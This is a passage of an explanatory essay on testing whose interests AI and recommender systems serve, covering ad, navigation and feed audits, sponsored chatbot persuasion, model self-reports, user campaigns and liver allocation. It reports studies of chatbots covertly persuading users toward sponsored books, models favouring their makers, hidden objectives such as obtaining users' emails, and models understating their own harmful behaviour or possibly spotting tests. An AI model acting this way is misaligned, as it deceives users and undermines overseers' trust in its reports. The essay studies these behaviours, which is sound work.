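*Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users test how an attribute such as age or location affects the adverts they see. The tool creates fictional people who differ mainly in that attribute, loads their data into a browser and collects the adverts that websites show them. Participants in a 15-person study used it to check their guesses about why they saw certain adverts. The tool can show that a system responds to a user's age, but a system that maximises the user's utility and one that maximises advertising revenue would both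 do that. To find out whose interests the system serves, the test would have to vary what advertisers or other users stand to gain.

### Stating a stronger preference

A user can also test the system by telling it that the outcome matters more to them than usual. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best. A system with an individual objective should therefore give the same output as before, as long as the user's preferences between outcomes are otherwise unchanged. With an aggregate objective, the output may change because the user's stake has grown relative to everyone else's.

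Suppose the system gives users A and B the same output and weights their interests equally. If A convinces it that everything at stake for A matters k times as much as before, the total for X becomes 10k and the total for Z becomes 6k + 6, so the output switches from Z to X once k exceeds 1.5. A could learn a great deal from this switch, because if X was available all along, a system with an individual objective and correct predictions would have produced it without any persuasion.

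In practice, it is hard to change only the strength of a preference. A driver who says "I really can't be late" also reveals that they would pay a toll or take an unpleasant road, and an individual objective should take that into account. If the output doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because A might have needed a k of 1.6 and reached only 1.4. A provider with an aggregate objective may also ignore such statements, since otherwise every user would have a reason to exaggerate.

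### Comparing with another service

A second opinion is most useful when the other service has the same information and options but a different sponsor and objective. Even then, two services may disagree only because one predicts better, or agree because they have the same bias. Comparing navigation apps can also mislead. In Pigou's network, a rival app can offer a quicker journey only because the first app's customers are staying off the narrow road.

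Software could help users spot adverts in a response. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on 44,727 chatbot responses, about 14,000 of which contained adverts that other models had blended in, and tested them on adverts in new styles. Detectors that locate the promoted product within the response remained largely reliable, but the lightweight kind best suited to a phone or laptop did not. Such detectors examine only what the response contains, so they cannot flag a hotel that the chatbot left out.

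Comparing chatbots from different companies can reveal a bias, but only if the comparison is large. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. They had to allow for some models responding more favourably to every story and some stories being less damaging than others. If a chatbot scores its maker's scandals 0.3 points more favourably than other companies' scandals, but chatbots from other companies also score them 0.2 points more favourably, only the remaining 0.1 suggests loyalty to its maker.

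Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, but found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 means a model is always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to others, the effects ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. Finke and Casper call such behaviour "undetectable through normal interactions". A user who asks one chatbot about one scandal cannot tell whether a mild answer reflects bias towards the maker or a minor scandal. The newest models from the four companies were the least biased, though this may be because they were better at recognising a test.

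### Other people's data as evidence

The most serious confound in all of these tests is that other people's data can improve a prediction made purely for the user's benefit. If y is an output and E stands for the system's best estimate, the two objectives are

individual: maximise E[uᵢ(y) | everyone's data]

aggregate: maximise Σ wⱼ E[uⱼ(y) | everyone's data]

The individual and aggregate objectives both use everyone's data, so the outputs of either can change when other people's behaviour changes. The individual objective uses the data only as evidence about user i and gives no weight to what happens to anyone else.

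For example, suppose a user has rated two spicy restaurants, with an average of 9 out of 10, while the average rating from all users is 6. Two ratings are not much to go on, so a sensible estimate of how much this user likes such restaurants lies between the two averages:

estimate = (n × own average + k × population average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of the user's own ratings, and k is larger when individual ratings are erratic or people's tastes are similar, since both make the population average more useful. With n = 2 and k = 4, the estimate for a spicy restaurant is 7, and the system recommends it over a pizzeria with an estimate of 6.5. If other users' average rating for the spicy restaurant then falls to 4.5, its estimate drops to 6 and the system recommends the pizzeria. The user's tastes and ratings have not changed, and the objective still counts only this user. Someone testing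 whether other people's stakes affected the output could easily conclude, wrongly, that they did.

Other people's data can greatly improve the advice a user gets. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A driver whose usual route changes after such an update may be getting better individual advice.

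Under an individual objective, the population average should have less influence as the user's own record grows. With 36 ratings instead of two, the user's own average would count for 90% of the estimate. A long-standing user with stable tastes might therefore be suspicious if the recommendations still followed the population average. This check does not work for traffic apps, because where other people are driving today affects a driver's journey time no matter how many past trips the app has recorded.

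### How many trips a driver would need

Even without confounds, a single user usually has too little data. Suppose an app reroutes 2% of trips for the benefit of other drivers, as in Google's ten-city experiment, and each rerouted trip takes 1 minute longer. Travel times also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. To detect the delay, someone would compare trips from periods when rerouting was on with trips from periods when it was off. The standard formula for the number of trips needed in each group, or arm, is

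trips per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%.

If the driver knows which trips are affected, d is 1 minute and each arm needs about 392 trips. If not, the delay is averaged over all trips, so d is 0.02 minutes, which is 50 times smaller. Each arm then needs 2,500 times as many trips, or about 980,000.

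| | Affected trips known | Affected trips unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference to detect | 1 minute | 0.02 minutes |
| Trips needed per arm | 392 | 980,000 |
| One driver making two trips a day | About 54 years | About 2,700 years |
| A million drivers making two trips a day | About half an hour | About one day |

The driver needs 54 years in the easier case because only one trip in 50 is affected. They would also have to know which trips the app would have rerouted when rerouting was off, and only the provider knows that. Comparing only the same commute at the same hour might reduce the standard deviation to 2 minutes, but a driver who didn't know which trips were affected would still need about 430 years.

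The provider's times are also somewhat optimistic because the formula treats trips as independent, when rain or a major accident slows many drivers at once. A careful provider would therefore spread the test over weeks, but it could still finish in a small fraction of the time any one driver would need.

A driver who found the delay still could not tell what caused it, because an error in the map could slow the same trips by the same amount. The driver would learn more from a screen showing that the recommended route takes 25 minutes and the main road 24, if those are the app's actual estimates. The screen would show that the app recommended a route it had estimated to be slower, which recorded trips alone could not show.

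### An experiment on noticing a sponsor

Language can give users more clues than a travel time. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested how well people notice them. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

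| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

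Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference, but adding instructions to persuade nearly tripled the rate.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. When the chatbots tried to persuade people without hiding it, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did named the right books 80.1% of the time. Most participants therefore failed because they never suspected anything, even though the responses contained clues. The chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often added caveats to books without a sponsor. When told to hide the persuasion, they reduced the gap to 29 words.

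Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But Salvi and colleagues had planned for about 400 people per condition to detect differences of about 10 points, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. Given the standard errors, the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. The two conditions also ran in separate experiments a few weeks apart. The labels may have helped somewhat, though more than half of the participants who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

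How much the persuasion harmed people is also unclear. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and 30–39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search condition. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest. A real sponsor might have a more expensive or less suitable product to sell.

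A user who knew which books were sponsored could detect an effect of this size in ten purchases. Someone making ten independent choices would pick five or more sponsored books only 3% of the time by chance, but 85% of the time if the chatbot raised the rate of sponsored choices to 61.2%. A user who didn't know which books were sponsored might shop for years without noticing the effect.

The experiment tested whether people notice a sponsor's interest, not whether they recognise an objective that covers a whole population. A sponsor needs the chatbot to argue for particular products, and those arguments leave traces in the text. A system that gives everyone output Z can describe Z accurately without disparaging the alternatives. The closest comparison is the neutral chatbot in the second row, where detection accuracy was 3.6%. But that chatbot barely changed people's choices, so there was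 also less to detect.

### Asking the model whom it serves

A user could ask a chatbot whose interests it puts first. How reliable the answer is depends partly on where the objective comes from. If it is an instruction in the prompt, the model can at least read it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) gave models hidden objectives of this kind, such as getting the user's email address, and questioned them after they had carried out the task. It aimed to train models to disclose such objectives, even when the prompt also supplied an innocent explanation they could give instead. An objective that comes from training is harder to report, because the model cannot read it in the prompt and would need some knowledge of its own tendencies.

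Models seem to predict their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking company policy, and asked the models to predict their own behaviour. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and more strongly still with other models' answers about themselves (0.35). Frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

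The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was that they reported lower rates of harmful behaviour. A chatbot's assurance that it puts users first may therefore reflect a general idea of how assistants behave, plus a bias in its own favour.

The mismatch extends to behaviour anyone can count. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-reported wordiness did not predict how many words they wrote.

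Admissions are also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model that had no planted objective. The model falsely confessed on four of them, including that it had a hidden objective and that its training had taught it to conceal its motives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training data contain so many first-person descriptions of inner states that a model can produce convincing ones whatever its actual state, which is a reason to distrust self-reports in general.

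Suppose a chatbot that secretly favours a sponsor denies it 90% of the time, and one that favours no sponsor denies it 95% of the time. If a user starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a denial lowers the probability that the chatbot secretly favours a sponsor from 50% to about 49%. An admission raises it to 67%, which is a good reason to check but far from proof.

Some self-reports are based on what is happening inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that planted a known concept in a model's internal activity and then asked the model about its own state. Models sometimes answered accurately but usually failed. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that long training on a task that required choices could lead models to report their learned preferences accurately,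 without being trained to report them. In the accurate models, the parts of the network that influenced the report overlapped more with those that influenced the choice.

Atkinson and colleagues' work suggests that developers could eventually verify some self-reports in this way. The method does not help someone using a commercial chatbot, who cannot examine the network. It also worked in a restricted setting, with preferences much simpler than a trade-off between a company's interests and those of its customers.

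Even if a model could report its own workings perfectly, it could not report everything that determines the output. A separate system may choose which products reach the model, and the model normally has no access to what other users receive. Users are therefore better off asking questions whose answers they can check, such as which other flights the assistant found and what each one costs.

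## Tests by groups of users and outside auditors

Users who compare their results can learn things that none of them could learn alone. If B receives Z and finds out that another user received Y, B knows that the system could produce the output B would have preferred. Groups also have more data. In the earlier example, a million drivers could detect in about a day a delay that would take one driver about 2,700 years to detect. But they would also need to know when the app was rerouting people, which is why auditors try to control the inputs themselves.

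### Four ways to collect evidence

In a data-donation audit, volunteers install a browser plug-in or send researchers a copy of their account data, and the researchers compare what different people received. DataSkop, an example given in Meßmer and Degeling's *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), collected YouTube recommendations about Germany's 2021 federal election. It recruited volunteers through public channels, so it reached some groups much more easily than others. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes an analysis of data from 347 TikTok users, whose feeds quickly became more uniform as they liked videos and followed accounts.

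Auditors can also create artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, and program each to behave in a set way. Meßmer and Degeling cite a study by Haroon and colleagues that trained 100,000 such accounts on YouTube by having each watch 100 videos of one political leaning, then recorded what the site recommended. Most platforms forbid these accounts, and some may detect them and respond differently.

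A paired-account test uses accounts that behave identically but differ in one signal, such as the user's age. The fourth design requires internal access, which lets an auditor read the code and logs or run experiments on real users.

| Design | Question it can answer about the objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donated data | What do real users receive, and does it suit them? | Users differ in many ways at once |
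| Artificial accounts | How does the system respond to a pattern of behaviour? | A program has no utility to measure |
| Paired accounts | Does one signal change the output? | Shows that the signal matters, not whom it serves |
| Internal access | What does the system predict and reward? | Needs the company's cooperation |

*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) describes an audit that uses internal access to test whether a user would get higher utility from another user's recommendations. Past data isn't enough for this test, because it includes people's reactions only to what they have seen. The auditor therefore sometimes replaces a user's normal recommendation with another user's and records the reaction. This exploration harms users when the substituted recommendations are bad.

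If a system has an individual objective, can give each user any output and predicts their tastes correctly, no user will envy another's output. Envy therefore suggests that the system has a different objective or predicts poorly. A lack of envy is much weaker evidence, because when A and B both get Z, neither envies the other, even though each would have preferred something else.

### An audit run by AI agents

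Most audits that compare different kinds of user cannot tell whether the system responded to who they were or to what they did. Older people, for example, have different birth dates from younger people and also click on different posts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separate the two by holding behaviour fixed:

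effect of a signal = E[Y | signal s₁, behaviour π] − E[Y | signal s₀, behaviour π]

Here Y is a feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, and π is the rule the account follows when reacting to posts. Suppose toxic posts make up 6% of younger users' feeds and 4% of older users' feeds. The auditor gives an older user's birth date to an account that behaves like a younger user, and toxic posts make up 5.5% of its feed. The birth date then explains half a percentage point of the two-point gap.

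The researchers wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey-based classification of political views. OpenAI's GPT-4o played each persona on 80 accounts on X. Twenty of these accounts kept the original profile, and the other 60, in three groups of 20, had a different apparent location, age or gender. The model's instructions stayed the same, so only these apparent traits varied.

The 1,120 accounts were active from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each had eight sessions a day, split equally between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, and the model chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views.

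| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in algorithmic feed | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Not statistically significant.

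The changes are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. X's feed showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts, so it wasn't simply matching users' politics. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figures reflect both the ranking and the different pool of posts.

Morosini and colleagues found that changing a profile signal had little effect on average. Of 18 average effects, two passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But when they estimated the effects separately for each persona, 26 of 252 passed the threshold, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests showed that the signals affected all six features of the feed they measured. The same change had opposite effects on different personas. If an older birth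 date adds two points of toxic content for half of users and removes two points for the other half, the average effect is zero even though the change affected every user.

Morosini and colleagues call the persona results exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. All the accounts were new, and X may rely more on profile signals when an account has little history. GPT-4o imitates people imperfectly, which could have affected the amplification figures. This matters less for the signal comparisons because the same model ran every account. Unlike the human participants in the earlier Twitter audit, the agents could not say whether they were glad to have seen a post.

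### How far one user's results depend on others

An aggregate objective gives weight to other people, so it is natural to test whether changing other people's behaviour changes a user's results. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, define two measures for this kind of question. Reachability is the highest probability of receiving a particular item that users can achieve by changing their own ratings. Instability is the largest change in one user's recommendations that another user can cause:

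instability of user 1 with respect to user 2 = max d(P₁ after user 2 changes their ratings, P₁ before)

P₁ gives the probability that user 1 receives each item, d is the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and the maximum is over all the ratings user 2 could give. The score ranges from 0, where user 2 has no influence, to 1, where user 2 can completely replace what user 1 receives. The auditor can vary user 2's future ratings and watch how what user 1 receives changes, or edit user 2's past ratings, retrain the system and compare the results.

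Sharma and colleagues tested two recommenders on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. One used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and film by a short list of numbers. With this recommender, most pairs of users had scores near 0 or near 1, so the second user could change almost nothing or almost everything. The other recommender, a neural network that processes ratings in sequence, was more stable but gave users less power over their own recommendations. Auditors who could query the recommender but not see inside it changed ratings slightly, compared the outputs, and found the same instability as auditors with full access. They still needed to change users' ratings, which a commercial platform would have to allow.

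Instability does not directly measure whose interests count. Suppose A and B must receive the same output, and B's tastes change so that Z is worth 3 to B instead of 6. The total for Z falls from 12 to 9, so a system that maximises the total switches from Z to X, which has a total of 10. A's recommendation changes completely, which is an instability of 1, although A's tastes have not changed. The system in the earlier restaurant example also completely changed a recommendation when other people gave lower ratings, although it used those ratings only as evidence about the user's own tastes.

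An auditor with internal access could tell these cases apart by checking how much the system expects each option to be worth to the user. A's expected utilities stay at 10 for X, 0 for Y and 6 for Z, so the switch cannot be due to a new estimate of A's interests. In the restaurant example, by contrast, the system's estimate for the user falls from 7 to 6. An instability of 0 would not prove that the objective is individual either. A feed that maximises each person's viewing time using only their own history does not depend on other users, but it serves the company.

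### Equal impact over time

A test of single outputs can miss losses that build up. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, treat the system and its users as a loop, in which people respond to the outputs and the system retrains on their responses. They distinguish equal treatment, which concerns one pass through the loop, from equal impact, which concerns the long run. If yᵢ(j) is user i's outcome in round j, equal impact requires the average

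(yᵢ(0) + yᵢ(1) + … + yᵢ(k)) / (k + 1)

to settle at a fixed level as k grows, regardless of the user's starting point. The level must also be the same for every user.

In one example, a lender offers loans of up to $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted. This rule treats borrowers equally, but poorer borrowers default more often on loans of that size and then lose access to credit. Limiting loans to three times a borrower's salary treats people unequally but may let poorer borrowers repay and build a credit history.

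A test for equal impact measures how a system shares out gains and losses, not which objective it has. In the bypass network, total travel time is the same whether the system always sends the same third of drivers along the bypass or has drivers take turns, so both options score the same on an aggregate objective with equal weights. Of the two, only taking turns gives equal impact. Individual guidance also gives equal impact, since all journeys then take equally long.

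Suppose that someone approved for a loan this year has a 90% chance of approval next year, and someone refused has a 20% chance. In the long run, both are approved two years in three. If approvals and refusals were permanent, the first decision would determine every later one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the starting point stops mattering if the loop can move from any state to any other and does not lock into a fixed cycle. These conditions alone do not guarantee that all users settle at the same level.

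To check for equal impact, an auditor would need each user's starting position and outcome in every round, as well as the outcomes of people who left. The records would also have to cover a long period. In the loan example, people approved in the first year are approved 32 percentage points more often over the first ten years than people refused in the first year, even though the difference eventually disappears. The auditor could get an answer sooner by estimating the yearly chances of moving between approval and refusal and using them to calculate the long-run approval rate.

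The result of a test also depends on which outcome it measures. Groups can have equal default rates but very unequal access to credit, because people who never get a loan cannot default on one. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 households at a time using US income data for 2002 to 2020, and average default rates for different racial groups moved towards a similar level. But an example scorecard in the paper gives 5.77 points for an income above $15,000 and subtracts 8.17 times the household's past default rate. The simulation required a score of 0.4 for approval, so a household earning less than $15,000 could never qualify under that scorecard.

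### Different objectives with the same effects

Groups of users and outside auditors, like single users, infer a system's objective from the effects they observe. If two objectives favour the same output in every situation tested, testing with more accounts will not help tell them apart.

Even a company's own experiment may not settle the question. Twitter compared users of its algorithmic timeline with a group that did not have it, and found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones. Meßmer and Degeling observe that the study did not show why. Brown, Nagler and Tucker later suggested that more people interacted with the right-wing posts, some of them to mock their authors. If so, an objective that rewards engagement and ignores politics could have produced the same result. X has since published its recommendation code, but Morosini and colleagues point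 out that outsiders cannot verify it without the model's weights and the data it runs on.

Auditors can learn more by creating situations in which the objectives conflict. A shopper usually can't change the commission on a product, but auditors could list their own products on a shopping site and vary the commission they pay while keeping price and quality the same. To learn how much weight the buyer's interests get, they would also have to vary price or quality.

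### Users who act together

Users can also try to improve a system's results without first identifying its objective. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) analyse campaigns in which people deliberately interact with content they believe an algorithm suppresses. In their model, the platform breaks everyone's ratings into patterns and discards those whose strength (singular value) is at or below a limit α. It then recommends the item each user appears to like most. A small group's tastes may fall below the limit, and its members then get popular items they don't want.

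For example, suppose 1,000 readers are split equally among 25 popular books, and each gives their favourite a 10 and every other book a 0. Four other readers give one niche book a 10 and every other book a 0. The strength of each popular book's pattern is √(40 × 10²), or about 63, while the niche book's is √(4 × 10²) = 20. If α is 30, the platform discards the niche pattern and offers those four readers a popular book they rate 0.

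Now two fans of each popular book, 50 people in all, give the niche book a rating of 5. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign works if the false rating η is lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite, and

α² < min(σ², η²·m + S) − η·√n·V

Here σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, m is the number of campaigners, S is the sum of the squared genuine ratings for the niche book, n is the number of popular books, and V is the largest total rating the campaigners give to any one popular book. In the example, the right-hand side is 1,250 + 400 − 500 = 1,150, which exceeds α² = 900. The four readers now get the book they want, and everyone else still gets their favourite.

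Meeting the condition guarantees success, but a campaign can succeed without meeting it. With only 25 campaigners, one per popular book, the right-hand side falls to 775 and the guarantee no longer applies. The weakest pattern would still have a strength of about 31.7, just enough for the campaign to succeed.

The platform also gains if it values accurate recommendations, because four more users get what they want. If it values engagement, it gains because the campaign adds 50 × 5 = 250 to total ratings. This second gain is nearly automatic, since false ratings count as engagement in the model. The model also omits the time campaigners spend on a book they don't enjoy, which could outweigh the benefit to the four readers.

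Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained other versions on data altered to imitate a campaign for ten less popular authors. Before the campaign, when a reader was known to want one of these authors' new books, the model recommended it between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the author. With the smallest campaign tested, the rate rose to between 90% and 100%, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the test groups had only 10 to 26 readers per author, and the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who liked the most popular books, a share few real campaigns could recruit.

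In the researchers' survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to change other people's feeds. People with worse motives can also influence feeds, for example by posting false negative reviews as a group. A system that a well-meaning campaign can easily change is also unstable in Sharma and colleagues' sense.

### Software that chooses for the user

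Users can instead run their own software that filters or chooses for them. In *Agentic AI* (2026), Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck trace the history of four earlier technologies that promised to act for users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. Ad blockers came closest to independence because volunteers maintained public lists of advertising sources that anyone could copy and change, and browser extensions applied the lists without the websites' cooperation.

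That independence depended on the browser. In 2019, Google announced Manifest V3, a redesign of the rules for Chrome extensions. Extensions could previously inspect and cancel each request a page made, but under the new rules they must give Chrome a limited set of filtering instructions in advance. Google cited security and performance as reasons for the change. Developers disagree about how much blocking power extensions lost. Firefox kept the older system, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. A platform can therefore weaken user-side software without banning it, though some users can avoid the restrictions by switching browsers.

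Filtering also cannot recover items the platform never sends. In the earlier example, user A's software could hide the political arguments in a feed, but it could not show gardening videos that the platform had left out. Gamba and colleagues note that tools for re-sorting feeds have this limit because they have no data on which other items the platform considered.

The makers of user-side software may also develop interests that differ from their users'. In 2011, the company behind Adblock Plus began letting adverts through by default if they met its standards for unobtrusive adverts, and it charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Some users may have welcomed this as a way to support websites, but the company now earned money from adverts it let through.

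The history of spam filtering complicates the case for user control. Early filters used shared lists of abusive senders, and people could openly dispute the entries. Large email providers later replaced these with private systems trained on data from huge numbers of messages. Inboxes improved substantially, but small senders found it harder to learn why their messages went missing or to challenge the decision. A system can therefore serve individual users better while giving them less collective influence over it. Gamba and colleagues do not claim that the improvement required this loss of influence, and their four cases cannot show whether it did.

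They argue that users can keep challenging such systems if outsiders can observe what matters, users have infrastructure that the platform does not control, and there is a formal way to contest decisions. AI agents partly meet these conditions. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, has a public specification, and anyone can propose changes or run their own software with it. But the governing board of the foundation that oversees it consists of companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and user organisations have no formal standing. Most agents also run on their provider's servers, where the provider decides which tools they may use and only the provider can read a full record of what they did.

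## Who is responsible and to whom loyalty is owed

Many writers on AI ethics hold that designers and users share responsibility for what an AI system does. Thoma argues that this view is hard to defend when only one of them could justify the choice. In her rescue and lane-changing cases, a user could reasonably refuse the option that a designer should prefer.

### Answering for a choice one would not have made

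If the designer of a rescue system follows the aggregate rule, a team may save nobody when it could have saved one person for certain. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold the system's local users responsible for this, because they did not set the rule and would not have endorsed it. If designers give users the cautious cars they want, the cars will almost certainly kill more people in total, and by the same reasoning it would be unfair to blame the designers for that total. In her view, anyone who has to answer for a choice has some claim to have it framed as they would face it. When the users' and designers' framings favour different options, no design can satisfy both claims.

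Thoma also distinguishes whose perspective a design follows from who controls it. A company could try hard to build what its users would want but give them no settings. She thinks most of the responsibility might then still lie with the company.

The conflict eases if designers and users each answer for their own decisions. A driver decides whether to switch on the self-driving mode, and in what weather, while the manufacturer decides how the car trades one risk against another. Under Thoma's argument, the driver has an excuse for the trade-off but not for switching the mode on in thick fog. Using the car counts as accepting the trade-off only if the driver knew about it and had a reasonable alternative, and most users of AI systems don't know what rule they are accepting.

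Another approach is to pool responsibility among users. Thoma cites the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who would hold all users of a type of car responsible as a group, because two owners may use identical cars in the same way and only one of the cars ever meets a stumbling pedestrian. If 100,000 owners each face the lane-changing case once and jointly pay £1 million for each death, staying in lane causes 300 deaths on average and costs each owner £3,000. Changing lanes causes 200 and costs £2,000. A shared fund therefore gives cautious owners a financial reason to accept the rule that causes fewer deaths. Thoma notes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also remove luck, and the manufacturer is the one that can change the rule.

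Neither arrangement removes what Thoma calls a considerable burden on users. They are often present when the harm happens, their own lives may be at risk, and they have to live with the memory. They may feel responsible even if nobody blames them.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object more broadly to holding individual users responsible for the harms of AI. One of their examples is the short notice telling ChatGPT users to check important information, which they say shifts the work of verification onto users. They accept that lawyers who cited invented material in court deserved their penalties. Their claim that blaming individuals crowds out pressure on companies relies on studies of the climate debate, so it may not hold for AI. But their objection is strong when applied to the choice of a system's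 objective. Unlike a lawyer checking a citation, a traveller cannot look up what a booking assistant was maximising, so whoever set that objective should answer for it.

### A public objective for allocating livers

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for deciding which adults are offered donated livers. On its page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it says it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Both are aggregate objectives, and when one patient receives a liver, another goes without it.

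For most adults on the list, an algorithm ranks the patients who match each liver by a Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Each term covers only the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the estimates, including age, blood test results and tumour size. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

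The five-year limit matters most for younger patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations say that the limit underestimates the benefit to the young, and explain that there were no data beyond five years when the scheme began. They cite a modelling study of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups had equally diseased livers by a standard index.

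The gap comes almost entirely from the second term. Without a transplant, the model predicted a median survival of 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. With a transplant, it predicted 1,599 and 1,573 days, both close to the maximum of about 1,826. The decades that a 30-year-old might live after the fifth year do not count.

A simplified example shows how much the limit matters. A younger patient would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while an older patient would live 0.7 years without and 12 years with one.

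| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 9.3 years |
| 15 | 12.5 years | 11.3 years |
| No limit | 32.5 years | 11.3 years |

Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the ranking. The younger patient comes first only if the score counts more than 13.8 years, and predictions that far ahead are much less certain.

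Ranking the older patient first isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Both patients can live if the older one goes first and another liver arrives within 2.5 years, whereas the older one would probably die if the younger one went first. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, so it leaves out the chance of a later offer. This argument fails for a younger patient whom the algorithm passes over repeatedly. The score also doesn't account for quality of life. One patient in the organisations' statement waited more than three years and described the time as existing, not living.

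### What went wrong for cancer patients

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* methods paper of November 2021, the committee monitoring the scheme had raised concerns that patients with liver cancer were among the groups receiving few offers. The paper shows how a choice that seems technical can act as a weight in an aggregate objective.

The model that predicted survival on the waiting list included the year a patient registered. It had no estimates for years after 2012, so the algorithm treated patients who registered later as if they had registered in the earliest year, which was 2009 for those with cancer. Predicted survival varied greatly with the year chosen. If using a different year added 300 days to every cancer patient's expected survival without a transplant, their scores would fall by up to 300, however ill they were, and other patients would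 move ahead of them.

The original cancer model was also based on only 660 registrations, with little data beyond two years because few patients were still waiting by then. Doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients, who therefore left the data when their risk of death was high. The statisticians had to correct for this, because treating these patients like any others who left the list would have made waiting look safer than it was.

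A working group ran 14 simulations. It compared deaths on the waiting list, total life-years and how often a cancer patient came first, so it considered both the total and how the scheme divided livers between groups. It agreed to place new patients in the most recent group of years. Because data on waiting-list survival were thin, it replaced them with a curve estimated from other registries and clinical knowledge.

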